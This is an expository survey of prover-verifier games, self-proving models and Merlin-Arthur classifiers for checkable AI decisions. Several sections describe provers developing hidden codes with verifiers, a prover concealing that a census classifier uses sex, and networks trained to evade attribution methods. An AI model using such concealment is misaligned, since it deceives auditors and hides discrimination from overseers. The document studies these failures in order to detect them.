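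Average loss can favor a verifier that checks nothing. In an invented example, 95% of claims are true. One verifier checks each claim and is right 75% of the time, on both true and false claims. Another reads nothing and gives every claim a 95% probability of being true. The average loss is 0.42 for the first and 0.29 for the second. Yet only the first is useful, because someone could run it repeatedly with fresh coin flips and take the majority answer, which would make errors rare. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if its error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1. The sum is 0.5 for the first verifier and 1 for the second.

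Their own protocol, *nip* (for neural interactive proof), replaces the averages with worst cases:

Verifier's loss = (worst error on true claims) + (worst error on false claims)

Prover's loss = (worst error on true claims) − (worst error on false claims)

It also lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. With these losses, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of the verifier-first game. In a variant called *mnip*, the verifier questions two provers that share a goal but can't communicate during the questioning.

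| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Problems it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | One | One message, then a decision | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | One message, then a decision | MA |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Several | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Several | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two, on the same side | Several | NEXP |

NEXP contains problems whose certificates may take exponential time to check, so a verifier that could settle them by questioning a prover would gain a great deal. But the complexity classes for this kind of questioning assume provers with unlimited computing power, so they don't predict what a trained network will learn.

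Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on two tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points and lines) were identical apart from the arrangement of their points. They gave the prover five graph-processing layers and the verifier two, and chose graphs that the verifier could not classify alone. With nip, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The one-message game, debate and mnip brought no improvement.

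This task suits protocols that let the verifier ask questions. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which is hard to answer consistently if the graphs differ. A verifier that can't send messages can't use this method, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the method is harder to learn with two provers. They conclude that the result reflects this task more than the protocols in general.

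The other task was to decide whether a short Python program matched a plain English description. For each problem, the researchers took two solutions written by people and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, insert a subtle bug into one of them. The typical bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and each message could be at most 150 words. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained both models on the conversations that ended in a correct verdict.

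Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The gains were largest for nip and mnip, at around 11%. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong all ten times, a rough measure of its worst-case performance. By this measure, most protocols did significantly better than the verifier alone, and mnip did best.

Part of the 11% may reflect a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone initially rejected too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, it became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little. But the change reduced the number of cases in which the verifier always failed, for every protocol and especially for debate.

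The experiments are also far from the theory. Worst-case theorems don't cover networks trained to do well on average, and Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use the more advanced training methods that their theory suggests. Their count of repeated failures uses the provers from training, so it doesn't limit what a stronger prover could do. The frozen-verifier test would be a natural next step.

### A verifier written by hand

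*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of training a reliable verifier by using a hand-written verification algorithm with a proof of soundness. The only network is the predictor, which must answer the question and then convince the algorithm that the answer is right.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how short such an algorithm can be. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 65 is 13, and sends the numbers −2 and 3 as a certificate. The verifier checks that 13 divides both numbers and that

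−2 × 91 + 3 × 65 = 13.

Any number that divides both 91 and 65 also divides the left side, so it divides 13 and can't be larger than 13. A model that answered 26 would fail because 26 doesn't divide 91. A model that answered 1 would need two integers that make the left side equal 1, but the left side is always a multiple of 13. No prover can get a wrong answer accepted, however much computing power it has.

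Soundness is a property of the verifier's algorithm and holds for every input and every model. A model's *verifiability* is the probability that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it, averaged over the inputs it is likely to receive. If the verifiability is β and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right on at least a fraction β − s of inputs. More importantly for the user, the verifier has tested every answer it accepts.

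Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train a model to convince a verifier. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce, so transcript learning can come first. According to Amit and colleagues, the now widespread training of language models with verifiable rewards implements the second method.

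Transcripts can be hard to collect if proofs are hard to find, but a developer can sometimes start with a proof and build a problem to match it. Suppose each prime p should come with the factors of p − 1, which can be very hard to find for a large prime. The developer can multiply some small primes, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2⁵ × 3 + 1 = 97 is prime, and the factors of 96 are already known. This only works if the problems built this way resemble those the model will be given in use.

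Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, gives a verifiability of 96% for a model trained on annotated transcripts. With a verifier like the one above, the user would know not to trust the remaining 4% of answers, although some might be correct but have a faulty proof. The task is modest, since schoolchildren learn a method for it. The paper's convergence theorem for transcript learning also relies on simplifying assumptions, such as concavity, that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

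### What does a learned verifier gain and lose?

A learned verifier can work even when nobody can state the test it should apply. Anil and colleagues didn't have to define a blue plus in terms of pixels or specify how the prover should point to one. In their example of checking code, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that it is impractical to turn the task description into a specification for standard formal verification tools. They also hypothesise that interactive proofs will scale best to real systems if the verifier can learn the protocol. To write a verifier by hand, someone must define the correct answer and find an efficient way to check it, which no one can do for the question of whether a loan applicant would have repaid.

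The verifier for greatest common divisors is guaranteed to be sound, even against provers that don't exist yet. A learned verifier has only a measured rejection rate, so the ombudsman would have to attack it again whenever the bank brought in a stronger prover. Training it also requires an adversary. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this means training a capable system to mislead a weaker one, and that such a system could learn to manipulate people as well.

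The difference matters most when the verifier stays in use after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models whose outputs are easier to check, while a self-proving model has every answer checked by a fixed verifier. A learned verifier could also check every answer, but its errors would then decide individual cases.

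Some designs fall between the two. In the plus-sign experiment, the researchers designed by hand how the verifier could look at the picture, and the verifier learned only where to look and what to accept. Designers can also restrict the messages. A message of 32 free numbers can easily carry a private code, but in a Merlin-Arthur classifier the prover may send only pieces of the input, so it can't add anything that isn't there.

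## What does a certificate made of selected features guarantee?

A prover that can't add anything to the input can still mislead the verifier, because it chooses which features the verifier receives. The certificate's guarantee therefore depends on how the prover learned to choose them.

### Picking words from a review

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks to predict how people had rated a beer from their written reviews. The first network selects some of the words, and the second predicts the rating from those words alone. Later papers call this *selective rationalisation*. Training minimises

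(prediction error) + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researchers set. The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The networks learn from the ratings only, and nobody marks the words that justify a rating.

In about 1,000 beer reviews, people had marked which sentences described the beer's appearance, smell and other aspects. When the network predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences marked as describing appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention. This is good evidence that the network found the right topic, though a word can come from one of those sentences without supporting the rating. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still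 starts from much the same objective.

### "Sea" for boats and "sky" for islands

Training rewards both networks for accurate predictions, but it rewards neither for a selection that makes sense to a reader. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that the two networks could develop a code, as any cooperatively trained prover and verifier might. For example, the first network could select the first word of the text whenever the answer is "no" and the last word whenever it is "yes". Yu and colleagues call this failure *degeneration*.

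Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the same problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, so neither helps to distinguish boats from islands. But if Merlin sends a patch of sea from every boat picture and a patch of sky from every island picture, Arthur can learn that "sea" means boat and "sky" means island. He then classifies every picture correctly, but someone who doesn't know this convention can't infer the class from the patch.

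Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code in beer reviews. From a positive review that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", a model by Lei and colleagues selected only the description of the beer's dark colour. Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks had divided the colour words into two groups, one for good reviews and one for bad ones. Lei's model was 76.4% accurate, against 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. The evidence is indirect, since drinkers may really prefer some colours.

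In a second, more telling experiment, the first network predicted the answer before it selected any words, which makes a code easier to learn. The second network reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight words per review, almost the same as the 87.1% from the full text. But a separate classifier that read only the *unselected* words reached 85.8%, so the selection left out most of the evidence.

### An adversary that copies the code

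Arthur can't detect the code from Merlin's certificates, because they always lead him to the right answer. He needs someone else to send the same certificates from the wrong pictures. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a second selector that tries to mislead the classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues call theirs Morgana.

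Suppose there are 100 boat pictures and 100 island pictures. All of them contain sea and sky, only the boat pictures contain a hull, and only the island pictures contain a palm tree.

| Stage | Merlin sends | Arthur's rule | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code | Sea for boats, sky for islands | "Boat" for sea, "island" for sky | 100% | 0% |
| Arthur protects himself | Sea for boats, sky for islands | "Don't know" for both | 0% | 100% |
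| Merlin adapts | A hull for boats, a palm tree for islands | "Boat" for a hull, "island" for a palm tree, otherwise "don't know" | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, Morgana can send sky from a boat picture and sea from an island picture, and Arthur is wrong every time. In the second row, he no longer trusts either patch, so Merlin's code stops working. Merlin then has to send something that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as a hull, which the island picture doesn't contain.

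Chang and colleagues give a similar argument for text. Suppose commas appear in 95% of both positive and negative reviews, while "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the helpful selector shows a comma for 90% of positive reviews, the adversary can show one for 90% of negative reviews, so a comma no longer helps distinguish the classes. If the helpful selector shows "delicious" wherever it occurs, the adversary can show it for only 5% of negative reviews. The helpful selector therefore does best by choosing words that are much more common in its own class.

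Their theorem assumes that words occur independently of each other within a class, which is clearly false for text. It also describes players that choose perfectly, and it doesn't put a number on how informative the selected words are when the players make mistakes. Wäldchen and colleagues set out to remove these limits. They also replace the separate players for each class with a single Merlin, Morgana and Arthur. Arthur's training loss is

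(1 − γ) × [−log P(right class, from Merlin's certificate)] + γ × [−log P(right class or "don't know", from Morgana's certificate)]

They set γ above 0.5 so that mistakes on Morgana's certificates cost Arthur more than mistakes on Merlin's.

To see whether real networks develop a code, the researchers trained Merlin and Arthur, without Morgana, on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 5. As the certificates shrank, the selected pixels held less information about the digit, but Arthur's error rate stayed lower than that information could explain. Arthur must therefore have been relying on Merlin's choice of pixels. When the researchers added Morgana, Arthur made more errors and this gap disappeared, even for small certificates.

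### Would another kind of adversary do?

Yu and colleagues use a different opponent, a classifier that reads the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to leave this classifier as little evidence as possible, so it can't select just a comma and leave out the useful words. With this opponent, accuracy on the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy on the selected words fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. This selector is trained to include all the evidence, whereas Merlin needs only enough to convince Arthur.

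A certificate made of selected features can still fail to guarantee that each feature is informative. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of four film reviews in which the selected phrases identify the class perfectly and the leftover text doesn't help. Yet each selected phrase appears in one positive review and one negative review, so it carries no information about the class by itself.

There is also a counterexample for debate, in which each input is a pair of consecutive numbers. One class contains (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. A first number of 5 occurs in both (5, 6) and (5, 4), and a second number of 4 occurs in both (3, 4) and (5, 4), so neither number alone determines the class. Merlin always reveals the smaller number and its position, and Arthur chooses the matching pair with the largest sum. If Merlin reveals that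 the second number is 4, Arthur chooses (5, 4) over (3, 4). If an opponent then reveals the other number, it only confirms Arthur's choice.

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, Arthur must also answer from Morgana's certificate alone. She could reveal only the first number of (5, 4), and Arthur would then choose (5, 6) and name the wrong class.

### Two questions about a certificate

Suppose Arthur receives only a patch of sea and says "boat". His decision must rest on that patch. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this a "certification of exclusion", because the unselected part of the input can't contribute to the prediction. No feature attribution for an ordinary network guarantees this.

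The assurance covers only Arthur. Merlin sees the whole picture, and his choice of patch may depend on any part of it. In the sea-and-sky code, Merlin sends a patch of sea when he sees a hull, so the hull determines the answer even though Arthur never receives it. Unselected pixels can therefore affect the answer, but only through Merlin's selection.

The design can't establish whether the certificate justifies the decision. In an example from Wäldchen (2023), *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, a verifier accepts a patch of water as proof of a ship. His decision does rest on the water, but pictures without ships can also contain water. For a refused loan applicant, the question is whether other people with the same three entries in their files belong to her class.

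### Precision and information

*Precision* measures a certificate's guarantee as the share of pictures containing the selected features that belong to the claimed class. If 90 boat pictures and 10 island pictures contain the same piece of hull, that piece has a precision of 90% as evidence for a boat. A patch of sea that appears equally often in both classes has a precision of 50%.

Let c(x) be the true class of input x, M(y) the certificate that Merlin selects from input y, and M(y) ⊆ x the statement that x also contains it. The precision of this certificate is

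p(y) = P[c(x) = c(y) | M(y) ⊆ x]

and the precision of Merlin's whole strategy, Pr(M), is the average of p(y) over all inputs y. A good average can hide some bad certificates, though not many. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 0.94, at least 70% of certificates have a precision of 0.8 or more.

Wäldchen and colleagues translate precision into *mutual information*, which here means how much the certificate reduces uncertainty about the class. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. If two classes are equally common, the uncertainty before any evidence arrives is 1 bit. Once someone knows that an input contains the certificate M(y), the two classes have probabilities p(y) and 1 − p(y), so the remaining uncertainty is

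H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = p(y).

The curve H_b bends downwards everywhere, so by Jensen's inequality the average of H_b(p(y)) is at most H_b of the average precision. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the original uncertainty H(c) gives

average information ≥ H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)).

At a precision of 0.94, the certificates supply at least 0.67 of the 1 bit needed. At 0.5, the guarantee is zero.

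A certificate's precision is hard to measure on complex data. Collecting all inputs that contain the certificate and counting their classes doesn't work, because a certificate large enough to indicate the class will probably occur only once in the dataset. A researcher could have a generative model fill in the rest of the picture many times and count the results, but the model may have learned the same mistakes as the classifier. If every ship in the training data is on water, the model will generate water around a selected hull. A classifier that responds only to water will then still output "ship", and the test will wrongly attribute this to the hull. Filling the rest with random noise causes a different error, because a cat-shaped piece cut from a plain black picture will look like a cat against the noise.

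Wäldchen and colleagues avoid the problem by deriving a lower bound on precision from completeness and soundness, two quantities that anyone with a test set can measure.

### Perfect precision on most of the data

Their first theorem assumes a perfect Morgana, who finds a misleading certificate whenever one exists. Call an input a failure if Merlin's certificate doesn't lead Arthur to the right class or if Morgana can lead him to the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let ε be the share of failures when Arthur uses the best possible rule:

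ε = min over Arthur's rules, max over Morgana's strategies, of P[x is a failure]

By the theorem, Merlin's certificates have a precision of exactly 1 on some subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data.

The proof deletes the failures and then shows that no remaining island picture contains a certificate that Merlin selects from a remaining boat picture. If one did, Arthur would answer "boat" to that certificate, because otherwise the boat picture would have been deleted as a failure. Morgana could then send the same certificate from the island picture and get the wrong answer, so the island picture would be a failure and would already have been deleted.

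Precision on the full dataset can be less than 1 − ε. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with a set of 14 pictures of fish and fruit.

| Class | Pictures with one item | Picture with many items |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six, each with a different fish | One with all six fruits |
| B | Six, each with a different fruit | One with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever he can, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, so completeness and soundness are both 12/14, or 86%. But each fish occurs in exactly one picture of each class, so someone who learns only that a picture contains the pike has an even chance of guessing its class. The same is true of every other fish and fruit, so the precision is 0.5.

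A larger set widens the gap. With 100 kinds of fish and 100 kinds of fruit, completeness and soundness both exceed 99%, but precision is still 0.5. Without the two crowded pictures, precision would be 1, as the theorem guarantees.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

The code works because the fish are spread over many pictures in one class but all appear in a single picture in the other. The presence of some fish is therefore strong evidence for class A, even though the presence of a particular fish, such as the pike, is no evidence for it. Morgana can exploit the code in only one picture per class, so her success rate stays low. The *asymmetric feature correlation*, written κ, measures how large this effect can be.

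Take a set F of certificates and look only at inputs that contain at least one of them. For a certificate z in F and a class l, compute

κ_l(z, F) = P[z occurs in an input of the other class] / P[z occurs in an input of class l].

Let F be the six fish and l be class A. Only one picture in class B contains any fish, and it includes the pike, so the pike appears in all of that class's fish pictures. In class A, it appears in one in six of the fish pictures. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1/6 = 6. Each input of class l has a highest ratio among its certificates, and κ is the average of these highest ratios over those inputs, for the class and set F that make the average largest. The fish-and-fruit data have κ = 6, and the larger version has κ = 100.

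A bank could have the same problem if 100 defaulters each had a different unusual transaction on file, and one customer who repaid had all 100. This can happen more easily when files are long. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of possible certificates in a single input.

### A bound for imperfect players

The second theorem lets all three players make mistakes, which requires one more quantity, the *relative success rate* α. It compares how often Morgana convinces Arthur of a class on inputs outside that class with how often Merlin does so on inputs that belong to it. It counts only inputs that contain one of the certificates Merlin uses successfully for that class. If Morgana succeeds half as often as Merlin, α is 0.5.

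Let e_c be the share of inputs in the worse class on which Merlin fails, e_s the share in the worse class on which Morgana succeeds, and B the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. Then

precision ≥ 1 − e_c − (κ e_s/α) / (1 − e_c + κ e_s/(αB)).

For equally common classes, the formula can be built up in three steps:

1. Merlin's successful boat certificates occur in at least 1 − e_c of the boat pictures. If they were common in island pictures, Morgana would succeed often. The odds that a picture containing *some* such certificate shows an island are therefore at most e_s / (α(1 − e_c)).
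2. For a *single* certificate, the odds can be κ times higher on average, as with the pike. Converting odds r into a probability, r/(1 + r), gives the fraction in the formula.
3. Where Merlin fails, his certificate may be worthless, which costs up to another e_c.

If Merlin fails on 5% of inputs, Morgana succeeds on 1%, and α and B are both 1, the guarantee depends only on κ.

| κ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information, out of 1 bit |
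|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | None |

The measured error rates are the same in every row. An empty certificate has a precision of 0.5 when the classes are equally common, so the guarantee in this example becomes useless once κ reaches about 78. A weak Morgana weakens the guarantee in the same way as a large κ, because the guarantee depends on κ and α only through the ratio κ/α. If she is a tenth as successful as Merlin, κ = 1 gives the result shown for κ = 10.

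### Can anyone measure κ and α?

In general, nobody can verify the assumptions about κ and α that the bound needs. Wäldchen and colleagues say that they can't currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. Turan and colleagues, who extend the bound to many classes by comparing each class with all the others together, say that they can't currently verify the assumptions about either κ or α. They use the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound in their experiments. In their view, the bound is useful because it replaces a question that can't be verified, whether the selected evidence is informative, with two error rates that can be measured. The error rates can replace that question only for someone who accepts the unverified assumptions about κ and α.

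Multiplying the worst cases together rarely gives a useful guarantee for images. If a certificate is a square patch of fixed size, a 28-by-28-pixel picture contains at most 784 of them, so κ is at most 784. With that limit, and e_c still at 5%, an auditor who wants to guarantee a precision of 0.9 would have to show that Morgana succeeds on at most about one picture in 16,000. If any set of pixels can be a certificate, the limit on κ grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

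Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a large κ won't matter much in practice. First, Merlin and Arthur have to learn their strategy from training data, and a code based on an intricate set of pixels probably won't work on new images. Second, they conjecture that when a large κ is hard to find, it is hard for Merlin to exploit, and cite Wäldchen's earlier paper as evidence. The first reason doesn't cover simple codes such as "send a fish", which is easy to learn and would work on any new picture with the same structure.

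For α, they argue that Morgana should do about as well as Merlin if her algorithm is at least as powerful, but they also construct a case where this fails. Suppose every image in one class has exactly three non-zero pixels, whose values add up to 100, and has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same three pixels among many others. Merlin shows all three non-zero pixels for the first class and any four for the second, and Arthur is always right. The three pixels are worthless as evidence, because they occur in both classes. But to fool Arthur with them, Morgana has to find three pixels that add up to 100 among the many in an image from the second class. With larger certificates, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Merlin never has to solve it, because images in the first class have no other non-zero pixels to choose from.

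Small tables of data are the exception. If a certificate is a single entry from a file with 11 entries, κ is at most 11. A program can also try all 11 certificates, so Morgana never misses one that works and α is at least 1. With the same error rates as before, the guaranteed precision is at least 0.85, and only the test data has to be taken on trust. The guarantee weakens quickly as certificates include more entries. Three entries out of 14 can be chosen in 364 ways, and with κ = 364 the guaranteed precision drops to 0.16. To guarantee 0.9, Morgana's success rate would have to be below about one in 7,300.

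### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with measured precision on images of handwritten digits, using only two digits at a time (2 and 4, then 6 and 9). Merlin and Morgana each selected a fixed number of pixels. The images are simple enough for small certificates to recur, so the researchers could count how many images shared a certificate and check their classes. All thirteen images that shared one certificate for a 4 were 4s, and all sixteen that shared one for a 2 were 2s.

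The experiments tested several versions of the two provers, Merlin and Morgana. In one, an optimiser searched each image for the best pixels, and in another, trained networks chose them. A hybrid version used a trained network as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana. The bound was computed on the assumption that κ and α were of the order of 1.

Measured precision was never below the bound, and the two were close for larger certificates. For very small certificates the bound dropped sharply, partly because it uses the worse class and Arthur tended to give up on one of the digits. The bound was also pessimistic in the hybrid version, where Merlin had to apply what he had learned in training while Morgana could search each test image directly.

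The result is encouraging but can't confirm the assumption about κ. A measured precision below the bound would have refuted it. A precision above the bound is expected if κ is small, but it could also occur if κ is large and Merlin hadn't learned to exploit it. That would be good enough for this Merlin, but would give no assurance about another one trained by a company with something to hide. The counts behind each certificate are also small. Thirteen matches out of thirteen are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true precision of only about 80%.

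### Hiding "sex" in census data

The census experiment, in which Merlin tried to conceal that a classifier accepted only men, tests this kind of company. The theory predicts that either the certificates will reveal the discrimination, Morgana will be able to exploit the code, or accuracy will fall.

Morgana could exploit the code of education and working hours. When the researchers required soundness and set a high penalty for revealing sex, accuracy fell to about chance. With a lower penalty and the same soundness requirement, Merlin went back to revealing sex despite the penalty.

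The same trick worked against post-hoc explanations. The researchers trained ordinary networks to predict sex while penalising them whenever an attribution method gave the sex entry a high score. They did this for six methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Each network reached about 98% accuracy, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the sex entry. A network without that entry reached only 75%, so the manipulated networks must have used it.

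The soundness figures are somewhat uncertain, because Morgana was an optimiser and could have missed a misleading certificate. With certificates of one entry out of 11, trying every entry would have been easy and would have removed this uncertainty.

### An auditor with her own Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those used in hiring. An auditor would test Arthur with her own Morgana instead of relying on the company's. If soundness is high enough, she can treat Merlin's certificates as the real basis of the decisions and inspect them for protected attributes such as race or sex.

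This proposal treats the classifier's decision on each past applicant as the correct class. The theorems assume that each input has exactly one correct class. Loan repayment would violate this assumption, since two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, but a fixed classifier gives both the same decision. With classes defined this way, a precision of 94% would mean that, on average, 94% of applicants with the same entries received the same decision, not that the decision was right.

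The auditor also has to allow for chance in her test sample. A formula in the paper gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points on both error rates, at 95% confidence, for 1,000 test cases from each class. If she measures error rates of 5% and 1%, the true rates could be as high as 9.7% and 5.7%. The guaranteed precision then falls from 0.94 to 0.84, even with κ and α at 1. With 10,000 cases from each class, it falls only to 0.91.

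She also can't be sure that her Morgana is as powerful as the company's Merlin, because only the company knows how powerful Merlin is. A regulator could reduce the problem by limiting the form of the certificates. If Merlin may send only one or two entries from a short file, it is feasible to check every possible certificate, so the company's computing power no longer matters.

### Informative features need not be causes

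Precision measures correlation, so it doesn't rule out proxies. In the main census experiment, the researchers had removed the entries for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. With both restored, Merlin could hide sex under the higher penalty and still reach 71% completeness with high soundness, mostly by sending the relationship entry. Morgana couldn't prevent this because that entry carries information about sex. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature counts as discrimination.

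The correlation may also exist only in the dataset. In a well-known collection of photographs, water strongly predicts the label "boat", although plenty of water has no boats on it. A patch of water can therefore have high precision on the test set and low precision elsewhere. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of their bound for this case, in which a certificate is either informative in the real world or over- or under-represented with one of the classes in the data. An odd certificate can therefore help a researcher find a fault in the dataset.

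*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) tests how often a selector relies on such a correlation. It adds punctuation to film reviews so that the punctuation correlates with the rating. The model of Lei and colleagues selected this punctuation in 78% of test reviews and had an accuracy of 72%. A model designed to ignore unstable correlations never selected it and had an accuracy of 87%. Morgana can defeat a code in which commas are equally common in both classes, but she wouldn't have prevented this error. The punctuation was informative in the training data, so she could seldom have found it in a review of the other class. A reader would immediately object to a comma as proof that a film is good, but the same error is easier to miss when a patch of water is offered as proof of a boat.

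## Does checkability hold up when inputs are high-dimensional?

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bound on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. A photograph from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, has 50,176 pixels even when shrunk to 224 by 224. Merlin has to find a small set of these pixels from which Arthur can name the object, and Arthur must not be fooled by any other set that Morgana might send.

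### Why pixel certificates stop working

The number of ways to pick 1,000 pixels from such a photograph has more than 2,100 digits. No program can search them all, so trained networks have to select the pixels. Turan and colleagues describe explanations made of raw pixels as hard to optimise.

The theory also gets weaker as certificates grow. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class contains a single all-red picture, and the other contains one picture for each way of colouring exactly m pixels red. Each set of m red pixels occurs once in each class, so κ equals the number of such sets, as with the fish and fruit. With 20 pixels and m = 10, κ is already 184,756.

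In Turan and colleagues' examples, the selected pixels also spread over whole objects or irrelevant background, so a reader can't tell which property of the object mattered.

### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

Their system, the Neural Concept Verifier, plays the same game with a *concept encoding*, a list of numbers that each stand for a property with an everyday name. For photographs, the numbers come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a list of several hundred numbers, and a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists u and v is

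cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Turan and colleagues use the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION, a public collection of web images. A photograph's encoding c lists its similarity to each phrase. Training never changes the encoder, so they can compute the encodings once and store them.

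Arthur is a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units. It first learns alone to classify pictures from all 10,000 scores. Two more small networks, the provers Merlin and Morgana, are then added to the training. Each prover receives the full encoding and selects 32 concepts. Arthur receives the scores of those 32, with all other scores set to zero, and outputs a class or "don't know".

Neither prover receives the picture's label, whereas Wäldchen and colleagues gave it to both. Merlin has to infer the class, so completeness is comparable to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. But Morgana also has to infer which answers would be wrong, so her task is harder than that of an attacker given the label.

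### The losses, with soft and hard masks

Arthur trains on the same weighted sum of two losses as in Wäldchen and colleagues' version, but with γ, the weight on Morgana's evidence, between 0 and 0.5. Merlin tries to lower his part of the sum, and Morgana tries to raise hers.

Turan and colleagues write Morgana's part in a more complicated form. It has a target that switches between the true class and "don't know", whichever Arthur prefers, and an extra term that depends on the gap between the two. But for any numbers a and b,

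max(a, b) + log(1 + e^(−|a − b|)) = log(eᵃ + eᵇ),

so their two terms add up to the original loss.

Selecting a concept is a yes-or-no choice, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually. The provers therefore train with *soft masks*, which multiply each concept's score by a number that can change in small steps. Arthur's weights stay fixed while the provers train. A *hard mask* then sets the 32 multipliers with the largest absolute values to 1 and the rest to 0, and Arthur trains on the result.

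The two masks can differ considerably. In this invented example, Morgana may select two of four concepts:

| Concept | Score | Morgana's multiplier | With the soft mask | With the hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Wave | 0.21 | −1.5 | −0.315 | 0.21 |
| Palm tree | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.168 | 0.14 |
| Gull | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.068 | 0 |

Morgana has learned that a strongly negative score for "wave" would mislead Arthur, but the hard mask gives him the true, positive score, which may have the opposite effect. Both provers therefore train on a slightly different game from the one used to evaluate them. A penalty on large masks reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Turan and colleagues suggest that more stable training with hard masks could strengthen the provers, and leave this to future work.

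After training, Morgana drops out. Merlin selects 32 concepts from each new picture, and Arthur answers from those.

### Results on photographs

The researchers tested the system on ImageNet-1k and on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes. They compared it with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that selects pixels and with ResNet-50, a standard image network that uses the whole picture. They also compared it with *concept bottleneck models*, which first compute named concepts and then classify from those alone, usually with a linear rule.

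| Model | CIFAR-100 completeness | CIFAR-100 soundness | ImageNet-1k completeness | ImageNet-1k soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Verifier | 83.32% | 99.99% | 67.04% | 99.94% |
| Pixel version | 15.27% | 96.31% | 35.06% | 99.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.45% | – | 76.01% | – |
| Linear concept bottleneck | 75.42% | – | 68.59% | – |
| Nonlinear concept bottleneck | 79.29% | – | 69.02% | – |

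For the models without provers, completeness is accuracy. The Neural Concept Verifier's completeness was far higher than the pixel version's on both datasets and slightly higher than ResNet-50's on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1k, it was nine percentage points below ResNet-50's and a little below that of both bottleneck models. On one graphics processor, the Neural Concept Verifier took about 20 minutes to train on CIFAR-100, compared with about 1.3 days for the pixel version, and about five hours on ImageNet-1k, compared with about three days.

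### Is the comparison with pixels fair?

The pixel version could show Arthur only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 picture (3%) and 1,000 of the 50,176 in an ImageNet picture (2%). Both versions sent 32 items on CIFAR-100, but a pixel gives only the colour of one dot, while CLIP computes each concept score from the entire picture.

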